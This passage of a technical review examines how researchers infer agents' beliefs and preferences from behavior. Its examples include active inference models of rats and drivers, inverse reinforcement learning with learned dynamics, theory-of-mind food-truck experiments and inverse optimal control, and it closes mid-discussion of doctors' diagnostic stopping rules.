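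The learning rules may explain part of the disagreement. In the version of the rule that best fitted Funamizu and colleagues' rats, only rewards count as evidence, and the estimated value of a good option fades when the rat doesn't choose it, so a rat that returns to it seems attracted by the uncertainty. Under Konaka and Naoki's rule, the value of an unchosen option doesn't fade, so a rat that stays away from it seems to be avoiding the uncertainty. The studies also differ in their rats, reward schedules and measures of uncertainty, so this comparison can't show that either sign is wrong. Fitting both learning rules to the same choices would be more informative.

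Other decision rules could also explain the rat's choices. *Model-based reinforcement learning under concurrent schedules of reinforcement in rodents* describes a task in which an option becomes more likely to give a reward the longer a rat goes without choosing it. A rat that understood this would return to neglected options because it expected more from them, but under Konaka and Naoki's rule those visits would look like positive curiosity. Recent models of mouse behavior in *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* include forgetting and perseveration, a tendency to repeat earlier choices regardless of their value. Perseveration alone could make a rat look averse to uncertainty. The rat may not estimate values at all. In a later study, Ito and Doya found that rats' choices better fit a strategy in which the animal moves between a few internal states,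 depending on its last choice and whether that choice was rewarded.

The rise in curiosity after a change in the reward probabilities may also come from the learning rule. With the fitted parameters, the estimate for an option that the rat visits regularly changes slowly. Suppose the rat expects a reward from such an option 66 percent of the time and fails to get one once. The rule lowers the estimate to 64 percent, and after five failures in a row it is still 58 percent. Konaka and Naoki derived the rule by minimizing free energy, but α limits each update to a small step toward the minimum. A full step would lower the estimate to 45 percent after a single failure. If the real rat learns faster than the rule allows, it will abandon a failing option while the model's estimate for that option is still high, and the model can account for this by increasing the rat's curiosity about the other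 one. The estimate of α, 0.058, is close to the upper limit of 0.06, so faster learning than Konaka and Naoki permitted may have fit the data better.

Konaka and Naoki also tried two other models. The first keeps curiosity at 1 and lets the desire for reward vary. Under this model, the rat sometimes stopped wanting food when the probabilities changed, which they rejected as implausible for a hungry animal. That objection is fair, but the model could never have detected an aversion to uncertainty, because it fixes curiosity at a positive value. The second was Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning model that tracks only the average value of each option. They let the randomness of the choices vary, and with this model the rat appeared to choose more randomly after a change. They concede that they can't tell whether this model or theirs is correct, because a parameter that varies over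 time can improve the fit of either one as much as one likes.

That seems too pessimistic. A researcher can use each model to predict the next choice from the earlier ones alone, before updating its parameters on that choice, and the particle filter already calculates these predictions. A model that needs large swings in curiosity to fit the rat's choices should do badly on this test.

### Curiosity and cybersickness

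Li and Wang applied the method to 16 people exploring a virtual forest, which often causes nausea and dizziness, known as cybersickness. Each person completed three four-minute sessions, which the researchers divided into 90 eight-second trials in total. They used the person's average speed to classify each trial as resting or accelerating, and the outcome was either cybersickness or none. Most people had negative curiosity. Three had positive curiosity on most trials and reported little or no sickness in questionnaires. Li and Wang conclude that people generally navigate conservatively.

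The evidence for this is weak. Konaka and Naoki warn that the method needs long records, and 90 trials is less than a quarter of what they had for the rat. Li and Wang also calculated sickness from changes in speed instead of asking people how they felt on each trial, so the action and its supposed outcome both come from the same record of movement. They call sickness a negative reward, but the setting they report for their simulations gives it a positive value in Konaka and Naoki's formula. If they didn't reverse the sign elsewhere, sickness is desirable in the model, and any reluctance to accelerate has to appear as negative curiosity.

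Konaka and Naoki found that the rat's curiosity rose faster when there was more to learn. Only seven of the 16 people showed this pattern, while two showed the reverse and seven showed no correlation.

Even with better measurements, a person who keeps resting may dislike uncertainty or may expect that moving faster will make them ill. In the model, they learn about sickness only from outcomes in the experiment, so it cannot represent expectations they bring from using virtual reality or getting carsick. Li and Wang could have asked participants before each session how likely they thought they were to feel sick at each speed, and used the answers as the model's initial beliefs.

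## Drivers following a car: learning beliefs and preferences together

In most of the studies so far, the researchers decided in advance what the subject believed, or at least how the subject learned. In *An Active Inference Model of Car Following*, Wei, McDonald and colleagues (2023) estimate nearly everything at once. They use recorded traffic to fit what a driver observes in each state (the observation mapping), how the driver expects the situation to change (the transition model) and which situations the driver prefers. This suits driving, where nobody tells drivers the probabilities, but it means the researchers must also use the fit to determine how much of each action is due to beliefs and how much to preferences.

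### The model driver

The recordings come from drones above a 175-meter stretch of highway in China. Wei and colleagues selected 1,254 trajectories in which a car followed another at no more than 60 meters, without merging or changing lanes. The trajectories lasted 14 seconds on average and almost five hours in total.

At each moment the model driver observes the gap to the car in front, the relative speed of the two cars, and looming, which is the rate at which the front car's visual angle grows divided by the angle itself. Looming is roughly the inverse of the time left before a collision. The driver sorts these observations into 20 hidden states and chooses among 15 levels of acceleration and braking, planning up to three seconds ahead. The researchers didn't define the states beforehand, so the fit also determines what each one means. The model has 7,670 parameters, whereas Schwartenbeck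 and Friston estimated two in the T-maze.

The driver scores actions by expected free energy, with preferences over hidden states instead of observations. Precision is fixed at 1, so a driver who chooses more consistently will appear to have more sharply peaked preferences. The model also uses an approximation that keeps planning manageable but leaves the driver little reason to explore. In the T-maze, the subject's exploration made it possible to separate precision from strength of preference, but the driving model offers no comparable way to do so.

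### Wanting a short gap or expecting a longer one

Wei and colleagues point out that infinitely many combinations of parameters may explain the drivers' actions equally well. A driver who stays close to the car in front may prefer a short gap, or may prefer a longer one and expect the gap to widen without braking.

A simplified version shows how exact the trade-off can be. Let g be the current gap, w the amount by which the driver expects it to widen by itself over the next few seconds, and x the extra distance that an action adds. The driver prefers a gap of m, and the preference falls off around it as a normal distribution with standard deviation s. If all actions leave the driver equally uncertain, their scores differ only in

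$$G(\text{action}) = \frac{(g + w + x - m)^2}{2s^2} + \text{constant}$$

The scores depend on the preferred gap, m, and the expected widening, w, only through the difference m − w. Adding eight meters to both therefore leaves every score unchanged, whatever the current gap.

Suppose two drivers are each 10 meters behind the car in front. Each can either coast or brake lightly, and braking adds 6 meters to the gap. The standard deviation s is 5 meters.

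| Driver | Preferred gap | Expected widening | Coasts | Coasts after learning that the gap won't widen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close follower | 10 m | 0 m | 67% | 67% |
| Hopeful driver | 18 m | 8 m | 67% | 23% |

The last column covers a hypothetical display that shows what the car in front is about to do. The hopeful driver will mostly brake if she trusts the display, while the close follower has no reason to drive differently. Recordings of ordinary traffic don't include this intervention.

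### A bonus for accurate beliefs

Wei and colleagues choose between these explanations by favoring beliefs that predict the traffic well. They look for the parameters that maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid b_t) + \lambda \ln P_{\theta_1}(o_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\right]$$

The first term is the log-probability of the driver's recorded action. Here b is the driver's current belief about the hidden state, and the policy π gives the probability of each action for that belief. The second term is the log-probability, according to the driver's internal model, of what the driver observed next, given the history h of earlier observations and actions. The parameters θ₁ cover the observation mapping and the transition model, and θ also includes the preferences and the planning horizon. The weight λ sets how much accurate prediction counts. (A smaller penalty discourages the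 fit from treating observations as implausibly noisy.)

Suppose that, in the recordings, coasting leaves the gap unchanged on average, with a standard deviation of 4 meters. The hopeful driver's beliefs then make a typical outcome about seven times less probable than the close follower's do. Since both explain the actions equally well, fitting with any positive λ selects the close follower. If the real driver was hopeful, the fitted model will predict all her actions correctly but assign her the wrong preference, a gap of 10 meters.

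The size of λ matters when the actions do contain some evidence about beliefs. Suppose the researcher knows from other situations, where the hopeful driver is right about the traffic, that she prefers 18 meters. Her coasting at 10 meters now shows that she expects the gap to widen, but the bonus still pulls the estimate toward what really happens. With unlimited data, the fit would give:

| λ | Estimated expected widening | Predicted coasting (true value 67%) |
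|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 m | 67% |
| 0.2 | 4.2 m | 45% |
| 1 | 1.4 m | 30% |
| 4 | 0.4 m | 25% |

More data would not correct these estimates. An ordinary prior loses influence as observations accumulate, but this one adds a term for every observation, so it grows as fast as the evidence from the actions. Wei and colleagues call it a data-driven prior, and it amounts to an assumption about how well drivers understand traffic.

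The assumption is plausible for ordinary changes in the gap, because drivers get feedback on those every time they drive, but less plausible for rare events such as sudden braking. Wei and colleagues remark that a subjective or inaccurate model of the world can explain many human driving behaviors, but their bonus makes such a model harder to detect.

They tried weights of 0.2, 1 and 4, and chose 1 as the best balance between modeling the traffic accurately and predicting the drivers' actions well. If all drivers had accurate beliefs and the model were flexible enough, these two aims wouldn't conflict. A conflict could therefore mean that some drivers were wrong about the traffic, as in the table, or that 20 states are too few to do both well. It would help to know whether the preferred gap changed with the weight, but Wei and colleagues don't report this.

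### Predictions and crashes

Wei and colleagues compared their model with three others. The Intelligent Driver Model is a rule with six fitted numbers that steers a car toward a desired speed and gap. The other two are neural networks trained by behavior cloning, meaning they learn to reproduce recorded actions directly. One uses only the latest observations, and the other also uses information from earlier ones. The researchers trained each model 15 times from different random starting points. They tested the models on other cars from the same lanes and on 100 trajectories from lanes in the opposite direction, where traffic was faster and less dense.

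| Test | Same lanes | New lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next acceleration | Better than all three | Better than the rule, level with both networks |
| Driving a simulated car along a human driver's path | Better than the rule and the network with memory, worse than the simple network | The same |
| Avoiding the car in front | More collisions than the rule and the simple network | No collisions by any model |

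The statistical tests behind these comparisons treat the 15 training runs as the sample, so they show that the differences don't depend on a lucky starting point, but not that they would hold on another road. In the simulations on the same lanes, all four models typically stayed within 1.8 to 2.8 meters of the human driver's position, less than a car's length.

The active inference model's collision rate was 1 percent or less in the best training runs but much higher in others. The rule-based model never crashed. Wei and colleagues conclude that their model is sensitive to where training starts and can settle on a poor solution.

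These results are respectable for a model that has to derive every action from beliefs and preferences. But they can't show that those beliefs and preferences are right, because the cloning networks predict about as well without containing either.

### A preferred gap of 18 meters

The fitted driver most prefers a gap of about 18 meters, with no difference in speed and no looming. Wei and colleagues note that this agrees with a theory that drivers try to keep the difficulty of driving manageable. It also agrees with the recordings, where drivers accelerated and braked little in such situations.

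The agreement with the recordings is weak confirmation, because the method makes agreement likely. If we assume that drivers know how gaps change, the gap at which they stop adjusting their speed must be close to the one they want. Drivers who settled at 18 meters but optimistically expected a larger gap would produce the same estimate.

The preferred gap of 18 meters also depends on the fitted beliefs. The model stores preferences for 20 numbered states, and a preference for state 7 can't be interpreted without the observation mapping, which specifies what the driver would observe in that state. Wei and colleagues obtain the 18 meters by combining the preferences with this mapping. Comparing the different training runs would be an easy check. If runs that predict equally well give different preferred gaps, the bonus has not settled which gap drivers prefer.

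The preference is for a fixed distance because the model driver doesn't observe its own speed. Wei and colleagues left speed out because earlier models had used it to infer the previous acceleration and repeat it. But many drivers probably think of a safe gap in seconds. A driver who wants a 1.5-second gap needs 15 meters at 36 km/h and 30 meters at 72 km/h. The model cannot represent a preferred distance that changes with speed, so its estimate of 18 meters may be an average over the speeds in the recordings.

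In one simulated crash, the model began to brake correctly, but its beliefs stopped responding as the car in front loomed faster, and its choice of how hard to brake became uncertain. The recordings contained no crashes for it to learn from. Wei and colleagues then kept the preferences but replaced the learned observation mapping and transition model with simple physics, in which the car in front keeps its speed. The new version avoided all the crashes in the same scenarios.

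This shows that the fitted preferences still make sense when combined with different beliefs. If they had mainly compensated for errors in the learned transition model, correcting those errors should have made the driving worse. But the new version also strayed far from the human drivers' paths more often. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the physics, which doesn't account for how unpredictable the car in front is. The preferences could also have contributed, as could the new version's different planning method, which had a shorter horizon. The experiment doesn't separate these causes.

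The model also describes every driver with the same beliefs and preferences. In the trajectory it predicted worst, it assigned nearly all the probability to one hidden state but spread its predictions over very different actions, probably because drivers in similar situations had done different things. They may have wanted different gaps or expected different behavior from the car in front, and a single average driver can't represent these differences. Fitting each driver separately would be better, but 14 seconds of driving is very little data for that.

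### High rewards or optimistic beliefs

The same kind of bonus appears in work on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's reward function from its actions. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) estimates an expert's rewards together with the expert's beliefs about how actions change the world. The researcher then has to distinguish an expert who finds an action rewarding from one who is too optimistic about its results.

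In reinforcement learning, the value Q of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the states that may follow:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \delta \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

R is the reward, P the transition model, V(s′) the value of the next state and δ a discount factor below 1. Since the expert's choices depend only on Q, we can replace P with any other transition model P′ and adjust the reward to make up for it:

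$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + \delta \sum_{s'} \big[P(s' \mid s,a) - P'(s' \mid s,a)\big]V(s')$$

A change in beliefs can be offset by a change in rewards, leaving all the values and choices the same. For example, a commuter takes a back road every morning, and getting to work early is worth 10 to him. He may be neutral about the road itself and believe it gives him an even chance of arriving early. With a discount factor of 0.9, taking the road is then worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 10, or 4.5. Or he may give it only a 10 percent chance but value the drive itself at 3.6, and 3.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 is also 4.5. Wei and colleagues use this kind of offset to prove that actions alone can't determine both rewards and beliefs. Their proof requires a reward that can differ from action to action. In the car-following model, preferences attach only to states, so they can't always offset a change in beliefs exactly, though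 the close follower and the hopeful driver show that they sometimes can.

Work on estimating beliefs and preferences together goes back at least to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016), which distinguishes the agent's reward, the agent's beliefs about the dynamics, and the real dynamics. The motive was practical, because an expert's demonstrations mostly cover the places that experts go and contain few observations of what happens elsewhere. The expert's choices can fill some of these gaps. If an expert makes a long detour around a forest, moving through the forest is probably unreliable, even if nobody has recorded a step there.

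Herman and colleagues tested this with a simulated expert that had to reach a goal on a map made from a satellite image. The expert's moves succeeded 80 percent of the time on open ground and 30 percent in forest. Their method needed fewer demonstrations than two standard methods to predict the expert well, and it estimated the dynamics more accurately. Its estimates also carried over better to a second map.

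The inference from the detour assumes that the expert knows what the forest is like and does not simply dislike forests. Herman and colleagues assumed that the expert knew the true dynamics, so they used a single set of parameters for the expert's beliefs and for reality. They limited the possibility that the expert disliked forests by giving the reward only two adjustable weights, one for the brightness of the image and one for the goal.

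Wei and colleagues say that this earlier method puts at most a very weak constraint on the accuracy of the expert's beliefs. That is true of its general form, in which beliefs and reality have separate parameters. But in the experiments, beliefs and reality shared parameters, which were fitted with equal weight to the expert's actions and the recorded outcomes. Apart from the hidden states, this is the car-following model's objective with λ = 1.

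Wei and colleagues varied the weight in a five-by-five grid, where a simulated expert traveled from one corner to the opposite one. They expressed the reward as a log preference over squares, much as in active inference. For comparison, they included a two-stage method that first learns the dynamics from the recorded moves, then keeps them fixed while estimating the reward.

| Method | Preference probability of the goal square | Impossible diagonal moves in the learned dynamics |
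|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1.00 | None |
| Two-stage | 0.36 | Many, in random directions |
| λ = 0.001 | 0.21 | Many, mostly toward the goal |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.43 | Fewer |
| λ = 10 | 0.41 | Fewest |

With almost no bonus for accuracy, the fit explained the expert's moves partly by an optimistic belief in diagonal shortcuts to the goal, and it spread the reward over squares far from the corner. Larger weights on the bonus removed most of the shortcuts and concentrated the reward near the goal. This made the estimates more accurate because the expert in this test had accurate beliefs. The bonus would have made them less accurate for an expert who really believed in shortcuts.

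### Why accurate beliefs make a copy more robust

Researchers often use inverse reinforcement learning to build an agent that performs as well as the expert. A common failure is that the agent exploits an error in its learned model of the world. The model wrongly predicts a very good outcome for an action that isn't in the recorded data, so the agent takes that action and fails. Other methods prevent this with an explicit penalty for unfamiliar situations. Wei and colleagues found that a strong accuracy bonus has a similar effect without that penalty.

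Their argument starts by rewriting the log-probability of the expert's actions, summed over a whole trajectory with later steps discounted:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t \delta^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_0)\big] + \text{error}$$

The first term is the total reward that the expert collected in the real world. The second is the value of the starting state under the fitted beliefs, which is the reward the copy's best policy would earn if those beliefs were correct. The error term measures how inaccurate the fitted beliefs are about the value of the expert's recorded moves. A strong accuracy bonus makes the beliefs accurate about those moves, so the error term is close to zero.

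The fit maximizes the remaining difference by raising the reward of what the expert did and lowering the value of anything else the copy might plan. In situations the expert visited, the recorded outcomes limit how pessimistic the beliefs can become. In other situations there is no such limit, so the fit moves toward the worst dynamics the model allows, and the copy learns to stay near those the expert visited.

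Wei and colleagues tested two versions of the method on simulated bodies that run or hop, using ten expert trajectories and a larger set of other recordings to learn the dynamics. Their algorithms did best in six of nine settings and came very close to the best in two more. In the ninth, a competing method with an explicit penalty did clearly better. The team suspects that the recordings there covered too little of the expert's behavior, and that the worst-case beliefs therefore made the imitating policy too cautious.

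They also derive a limit on how much worse than the expert a copy can perform. Apart from other constants, the limit multiplies the error in reproducing the expert's actions by 1/(1 − δ) and the square root of the error in the dynamics by 1/(1 − δ)². At the discount factor of δ = 0.99 that they used for the simulated bodies, these factors are 100 and 10,000. Small mistakes about what an action does can therefore make the copy perform much worse over a long run.

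Caution in unfamiliar situations is usually welcome in a robot, whether or not the expert shared it, but it is a problem for a researcher who wants to know what the expert believes. Suppose the recordings contain no tailgating. The fit can make tailgating unattractive either by lowering its reward or by making it appear dangerous. No recorded outcome helps decide between the two, so the accuracy bonus has no effect and beliefs again can't be separated from preferences. A fitted belief that tailgating ends badly would then be weak evidence of what drivers think.

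As λ grows, the fitted beliefs approach the real dynamics wherever there are enough recordings, which is close to what economists call rational expectations. Wei and colleagues leave the search for suitable priors for human demonstrators with biased beliefs to future work. Such a prior would have to specify which mistakes people tend to make, whereas λ only limits the size of those mistakes.

### Learning preferences from what experts see next

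Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, take a simpler approach and treat whatever an expert observes next as what the expert prefers. They train a neural network on 5,000 pairs of consecutive observations to estimate the probability of each next observation given the current one. A new agent then uses this distribution as its prior preferences.

In one of their tasks, a car in a valley has too weak an engine to drive straight up to its goal, so it first has to back up the opposite slope to gain speed. A fixed preference for the summit gives the agent little guidance, because the first useful moves take it away from the goal. The learned preferences include the detour. Shin and colleagues report that agents with these preferences learned more efficiently than agents with a fixed preference for the goal, and did better than a standard inverse reinforcement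 learning method on this task and on balancing a pole. Behavior cloning did about as well as these agents with the car and better with the pole.

They conclude that their reward makes inverse reinforcement learning "free from an ill-posed state", meaning that the answer is now unique. It is unique because they have changed the question. The learned distribution is

$$P(o' \mid o) = \sum_a P(o' \mid o, a)\,\pi(a \mid o)$$

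where o is the current observation, o′ the next one and π the expert's policy. With enough data anybody can estimate this, but it combines the expert's choices with the workings of the environment, and the choices already combine the expert's beliefs and desires. If the close follower and the hopeful driver both coast at 10 meters and the gap stays the same, the method will learn a preference for 10 meters from both.

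In the valley, the expert backs up because it knows the engine is too weak to climb straight to the summit, but Shin and colleagues' method records this as a preference for backing up. Given a stronger engine, an agent that preferred the summit and understood the change would drive straight there, while an agent with the learned preferences would still be drawn to the opposite slope. The method can therefore produce a competent agent for the same environment without revealing what the expert was trying to achieve.

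Nguyen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Neurorobot Policy under Limited Demonstration Data through Preference Regret*, also learn preferences from experts, but let the robot improve on them. For each task, the robot gets only five demonstrations. It learns to predict the states that occur on successful attempts, first from the expert's and later from its own as well, and treats these as its preferences. When it plans, it compares the reward it predicts for its own course, r, with the reward it predicts for the preferred states, r_p. It then gives each step the score

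$$r - (r_p - r) + \text{a small bonus for uncertainty}$$

The difference r_p − r is the "preference regret". The robot loses points for departing from the preferred course when that course is better, and gains points when it has found something better than the demonstration, because the regret is then negative.

This robot had the highest or joint highest success rate in each of 32 simulated tasks, such as opening a drawer or switching on a light. Its success rate was near 100 percent in many tasks, but only 8 percent for inserting a peg. On a real robot arm, it reached a target in 34 percent of attempts, compared with 29 percent for the next best method. That difference is well within the variation between trials.

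A demonstrator's false belief does less harm in Nguyen and colleagues' method than in Shin and colleagues', because a robot that discovers an unnecessary detour can drop it. But the robot can judge the detour unnecessary only because the task supplies a reward for success, so Nguyen and colleagues must know in advance what the demonstrator is supposed to achieve. In highway driving, the researcher doesn't know this in advance, because the gap a driver wants to keep from the car ahead is part of what the researcher is trying to infer.

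## Search and navigation: how information-seeking helps separate beliefs from desires

Drivers in recordings of highway traffic rarely give anything up just to learn more, but people and animals searching for something often do. How much effort they spend on looking depends on what they expect to see. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) studied how observers use this to infer what someone else believes and wants.

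In their scenario, a student leaves his office to buy lunch from a food truck. There are three trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) but only two parking spots, and one spot may be empty. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

Sixteen people watched an animation of this path. They judged that the student liked Mexican food best, then Korean, then Lebanese, even though no Mexican truck appeared on the screen. They also judged that he had probably expected to find the Mexican truck in the far spot. Walking past the Korean truck shows that he hoped for something better, and he turned back because the Lebanese truck wasn't it.

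Baker and colleagues model the observer as working backward from a rational planner. The student's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which means that he can't see the whole state of the world and has to act on his beliefs about it. He gets a different utility from each truck and pays a small cost for every step. For a single action A, the observer's inference is

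$$P(B, D, P, S \mid A) \propto P(A \mid B_1, D)\,P(B_1 \mid P, B_0)\,P(P \mid S)\,P(B_0, D, S)$$

S is the situation, P is what the student sees in it, B₀ and B₁ are his beliefs before and after seeing it (together B), and D is his desires. From right to left, the factors are the observer's prior, what the student can see from where he stands, how he updates his beliefs, and how he acts on them. He chooses by a softmax rule.

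They compared this model with three simpler ones:

- TrueBelief assumes that the student knows where every truck is. Such a student would have no reason to walk around the building and back.
- NoCost makes walking free, so a detour is no longer evidence that he hoped for something.
- MotionHeuristic has no planner. It treats movement toward a truck as a sign of wanting it, with 10 adjustable weights in the first experiment and 48 in the second.

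Baker and colleagues report that the full model accurately predicted people's ratings in both experiments, while TrueBelief could not reproduce people's joint inferences about beliefs and desires. They also conclude that an account of these judgments must include the effort of walking. In the second experiment, people also had to infer the state of the world. For instance, if the student goes behind the building and doesn't come back, there is probably a truck there that he prefers to the Korean one. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011) had already proposed a model of attributing beliefs and desires jointly in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*.

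Success here means agreement with human observers. The student is a triangle on a screen, so nobody can check whether the observers were right about him. The experiments are good evidence that people reason as if they were inverting a planner, but they don't show how accurate that reasoning is about real people.

### How much one walk can settle

The student's path determines the order of his preferences better than it determines how strongly he held his expectation. Let p be the probability he gives to the Mexican truck being in the far spot, and G the number of extra minutes he would walk to eat there instead of at the Korean truck. The walk out takes w minutes and the walk back r minutes. If he would always rather come back than eat Lebanese food, the benefit of looking, compared with eating Korean food right away, is

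$$pG - w - (1-p)\,r$$

He pays for the walk out whatever he finds, but for the walk back only if the Mexican truck isn't there. Now take two students, both with a precision of 1, who choose between looking and not looking:

| Student | p | G | Looks if it is 2 minutes each way | Looks if the way out is 4 minutes longer | Looks if the way back is 4 minutes longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful | 80% | 5 | 83% | 8% | 69% |
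| Keen | 40% | 12 | 83% | 8% | 31% |

Both students would produce the animated path equally often. Making the way out longer would not tell them apart, but making the way back longer would (say, because a door locks behind them), since the keen student expects to need it more often. Each extra minute on the way back lowers the log-odds of looking by 1 − p times as much as an extra minute on the way out. The ratio of the two effects therefore gives the student's belief, even if the researcher doesn't know G or the precision.

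The student's behavior after looking is easier to interpret. Once he has seen both trucks, he knows where they are, so his choice depends only on how much he likes each one and how far he has to walk. A researcher can measure G on days when both trucks are in plain view, then use it to infer p from how often the student looks on other days. Looking helps the researcher because it separates behavior that depends on the student's expectations from behavior that doesn't.

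### Foraging with a wrong model of the world

The food trucks stay put, so one look is enough to resolve uncertainty about them. In the wild, food disappears and grows back, and an animal has to keep updating its beliefs about places it can't see. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) developed a method for this case in *Inverse Rational Control*. They assume that the animal knows how the task works in general but may be wrong about the numbers, such as how fast food returns, and that it acts rationally on this model, apart from some randomness. The researcher sees what the animal observes and does, but has to infer its beliefs together with the numbers it assumes and the costs it assigns to its actions.

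Their method is expectation-maximization, which alternates between two steps. The first takes the current guess about the parameters θ and works out which sequences of beliefs b would explain the animal's actions a and observations o. The second changes θ to increase

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \ln P(a_t \mid b_t, \theta) + \sum_t \ln P(b_{t+1} \mid b_t, a_t, o_{t+1}, \theta)\Big]$$

averaged over those beliefs. The first sum depends on both the rewards and the assumed dynamics, because both affect which action looks best. The second depends only on the assumed dynamics and how the animal learns. No simple formula gives the best θ, so the program follows the gradient. The true dynamics of the world don't influence the answer once the observations are known. The method therefore has no bonus for accurate beliefs of the kind used for drivers, and it is free to conclude that the animal is wrong.

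Wu and colleagues tested it on a simulated agent with two feeding boxes. Food appears in each box and disappears again at random, and a colored light gives an unreliable hint about whether it is there. The agent can wait, walk between the boxes or push a button to open one. They gave it these beliefs:

| Chance per time step | True value | Agent's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Food appears in box 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
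| Food appears in box 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Food disappears from box 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Food disappears from box 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The agent also thought the colors were slightly more informative than they were. It gained a reward of 1 for food and 0.2 for resting in the middle, and lost 0.3 for pushing the button and 0.2 for each move. From 5,000 time steps, the method recovered values close to the agent's own, and the inferred beliefs closely matched its actual beliefs. A second agent with the estimated parameters divided its time between the locations much as the first did and waited about as long between button pushes.

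The researchers attribute the remaining error to limited data. They describe a mismatch in which higher appearance rates and lower disappearance rates go with a higher cost of pushing the button. The agent's own disappearance rates were too high, so this remark probably describes the errors in the estimates. If so, the errors follow the usual trade-off. An agent that expects more food should open the boxes more often, and a higher cost of pushing cancels this out. The similar behavior of the second agent is then weak evidence that the parameters are right, because errors of this kind leave behavior nearly unchanged.

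How long an animal waits before checking a box again depends on both how fast it thinks food returns and how much effort the food is worth to it. Suppose that food stays once it appears and there are no colored lights. One animal thinks that an empty box has a 20 percent chance of refilling at each step, and opens it once the chance of food reaches 45 percent. Another thinks that the chance of refilling is 10 percent per step, and opens the box once the chance of food reaches 25 percent. Both come back after three steps. If the experimenter halves the amount of food, each animal needs twice the chance of finding it to make the effort worthwhile. The first now waits 11 steps, until the chance reaches 90 percent, and the second waits 7, until it reaches 50 percent. Many combinations of believed refill rate and willingness to make the effort fit a single waiting time, but observing how the wait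 changes with the amount of food can distinguish them.

### Poor eyesight or a liking for light

Wu and colleagues assume that the researcher knows what the animal has observed, but in many movement tasks the researcher sees only the movement. A person reaching for a cup acts on an imprecise sense of where their hand is, and sends commands to their muscles that nobody records. Straub, Schultheis and colleagues presented a method for such cases in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty* (NeurIPS 2023).

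A person's next position depends on their belief, which depends on everything they have seen so far. The method therefore tracks position and belief, which together contain all that matters for the next step. At each step, it keeps a normal distribution over the person's possible best guesses, predicts the next position, compares the prediction with the recording and revises the distribution. Exact calculation is impossible when the movements are nonlinear, so the method uses straight-line approximations around the recorded path. One pass through the recording gives an approximate likelihood, and a program then adjusts the parameters to increase it.

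Straub and colleagues estimated four parameters in each of four tasks: the penalty for effort, the penalty for still moving at the end, the noise in the person's movements and the noise in their perception. For each task, they simulated 50 trajectories for each of 100 sets of parameters. The table shows the median error as a share of the true value. The baseline is an established type of method that doesn't model perception.

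| Task | New method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-jointed arm | 11% | 93% |
| Walking to a target | 31% | 199% |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 12% | 221% |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 41% | 382% |

All the data came from simulated agents, even for the two tasks described as human behavioral tasks. The baseline was also unlikely to estimate the perceptual noise well, because it doesn't represent what the agent perceives. Still, the errors in the reaching and pendulum tasks are small enough for the estimates to be useful, provided the model roughly describes how real people plan.

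Their last test is closest to the problem of separating belief from desire. An agent has to reach a target in a dark room with a light at one side. Its sense of its own position gets worse with distance from the light. In the main example, the error has a standard deviation of 1 meter at 5 meters from the light and 10 centimeters at half a meter. The agent first walks away from its target to the light, then heads back toward the target. It might do this to find out where it is, or because it likes the light. The simulated agent did not like the light, and the new method correctly attributed the detour to poor perception. The baseline inferred that the agent wanted to be on that side of the room.

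A broader test with 100 random sets of parameters gave a less clear result. The new method estimated the perceptual noise fairly accurately, while the baseline failed completely. But the two did about equally well at estimating the liking for the light, and the baseline was better at locating the target. This is probably because the agent goes to the light anyway. In other simulations by Straub and colleagues, adding a liking for the light hardly changed the path of an agent that already went there for information.

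An experimenter could separate the two motives by giving the agent the information in advance. If a display showed the agent its exact position, an agent that wanted only information would walk straight to the target, while one that enjoyed the light would still make the detour. Similarly, the food-truck student might just like a walk before lunch. An experimenter could test this by giving him a live camera view of the far parking spot and seeing whether he still makes the detour.

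The inferred preferences also depend on how the researcher assumes the agent plans. Straub and colleagues also simulated an agent that ignores its own uncertainty when it plans. This agent goes to the light only if it likes being there. A researcher who wrongly assumed that everybody plans this way would interpret every detour as a liking for light.

The method also solves a narrower problem than separating beliefs from desires in general. The simulated agents see poorly but know exactly how poorly, so none of them has a false belief about the world. The method would probably also handle the food-truck student badly, because it summarizes a belief as a single best guess with some spread around it. The student thinks the far spot holds one of two trucks, and those two possibilities can't be averaged into a single guess.

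### What a doctor's haste reveals

A person who is looking for something also has to decide when to stop. In *Inverse Active Sensing* (2020), Jarrett and van der Schaar infer a doctor's priorities from the tests the doctor orders and the moment at which the doctor makes a diagnosis. A complication may end the process at any time, and its probability depends on both the disease and the test. The doctor tries to minimize the expected value of

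$$\text{loss} = a_\theta\,[\text{wrong diagnosis}] + b_\theta\,[\text{complication comes first}] + \text{cost of the tests}$$

where θ is the patient's true disease and each bracket is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The weights a and b can differ between diseases.

A doctor who orders no further test may be confident, may not mind being wrong, or may fear the delay. Suppose that one more test would settle the diagnosis. It costs c, and with probability d a complication will occur before the result arrives. A doctor who is confident to degree q in the current diagnosis should stop if

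$$(1-q)\,a < c + d\,b$$

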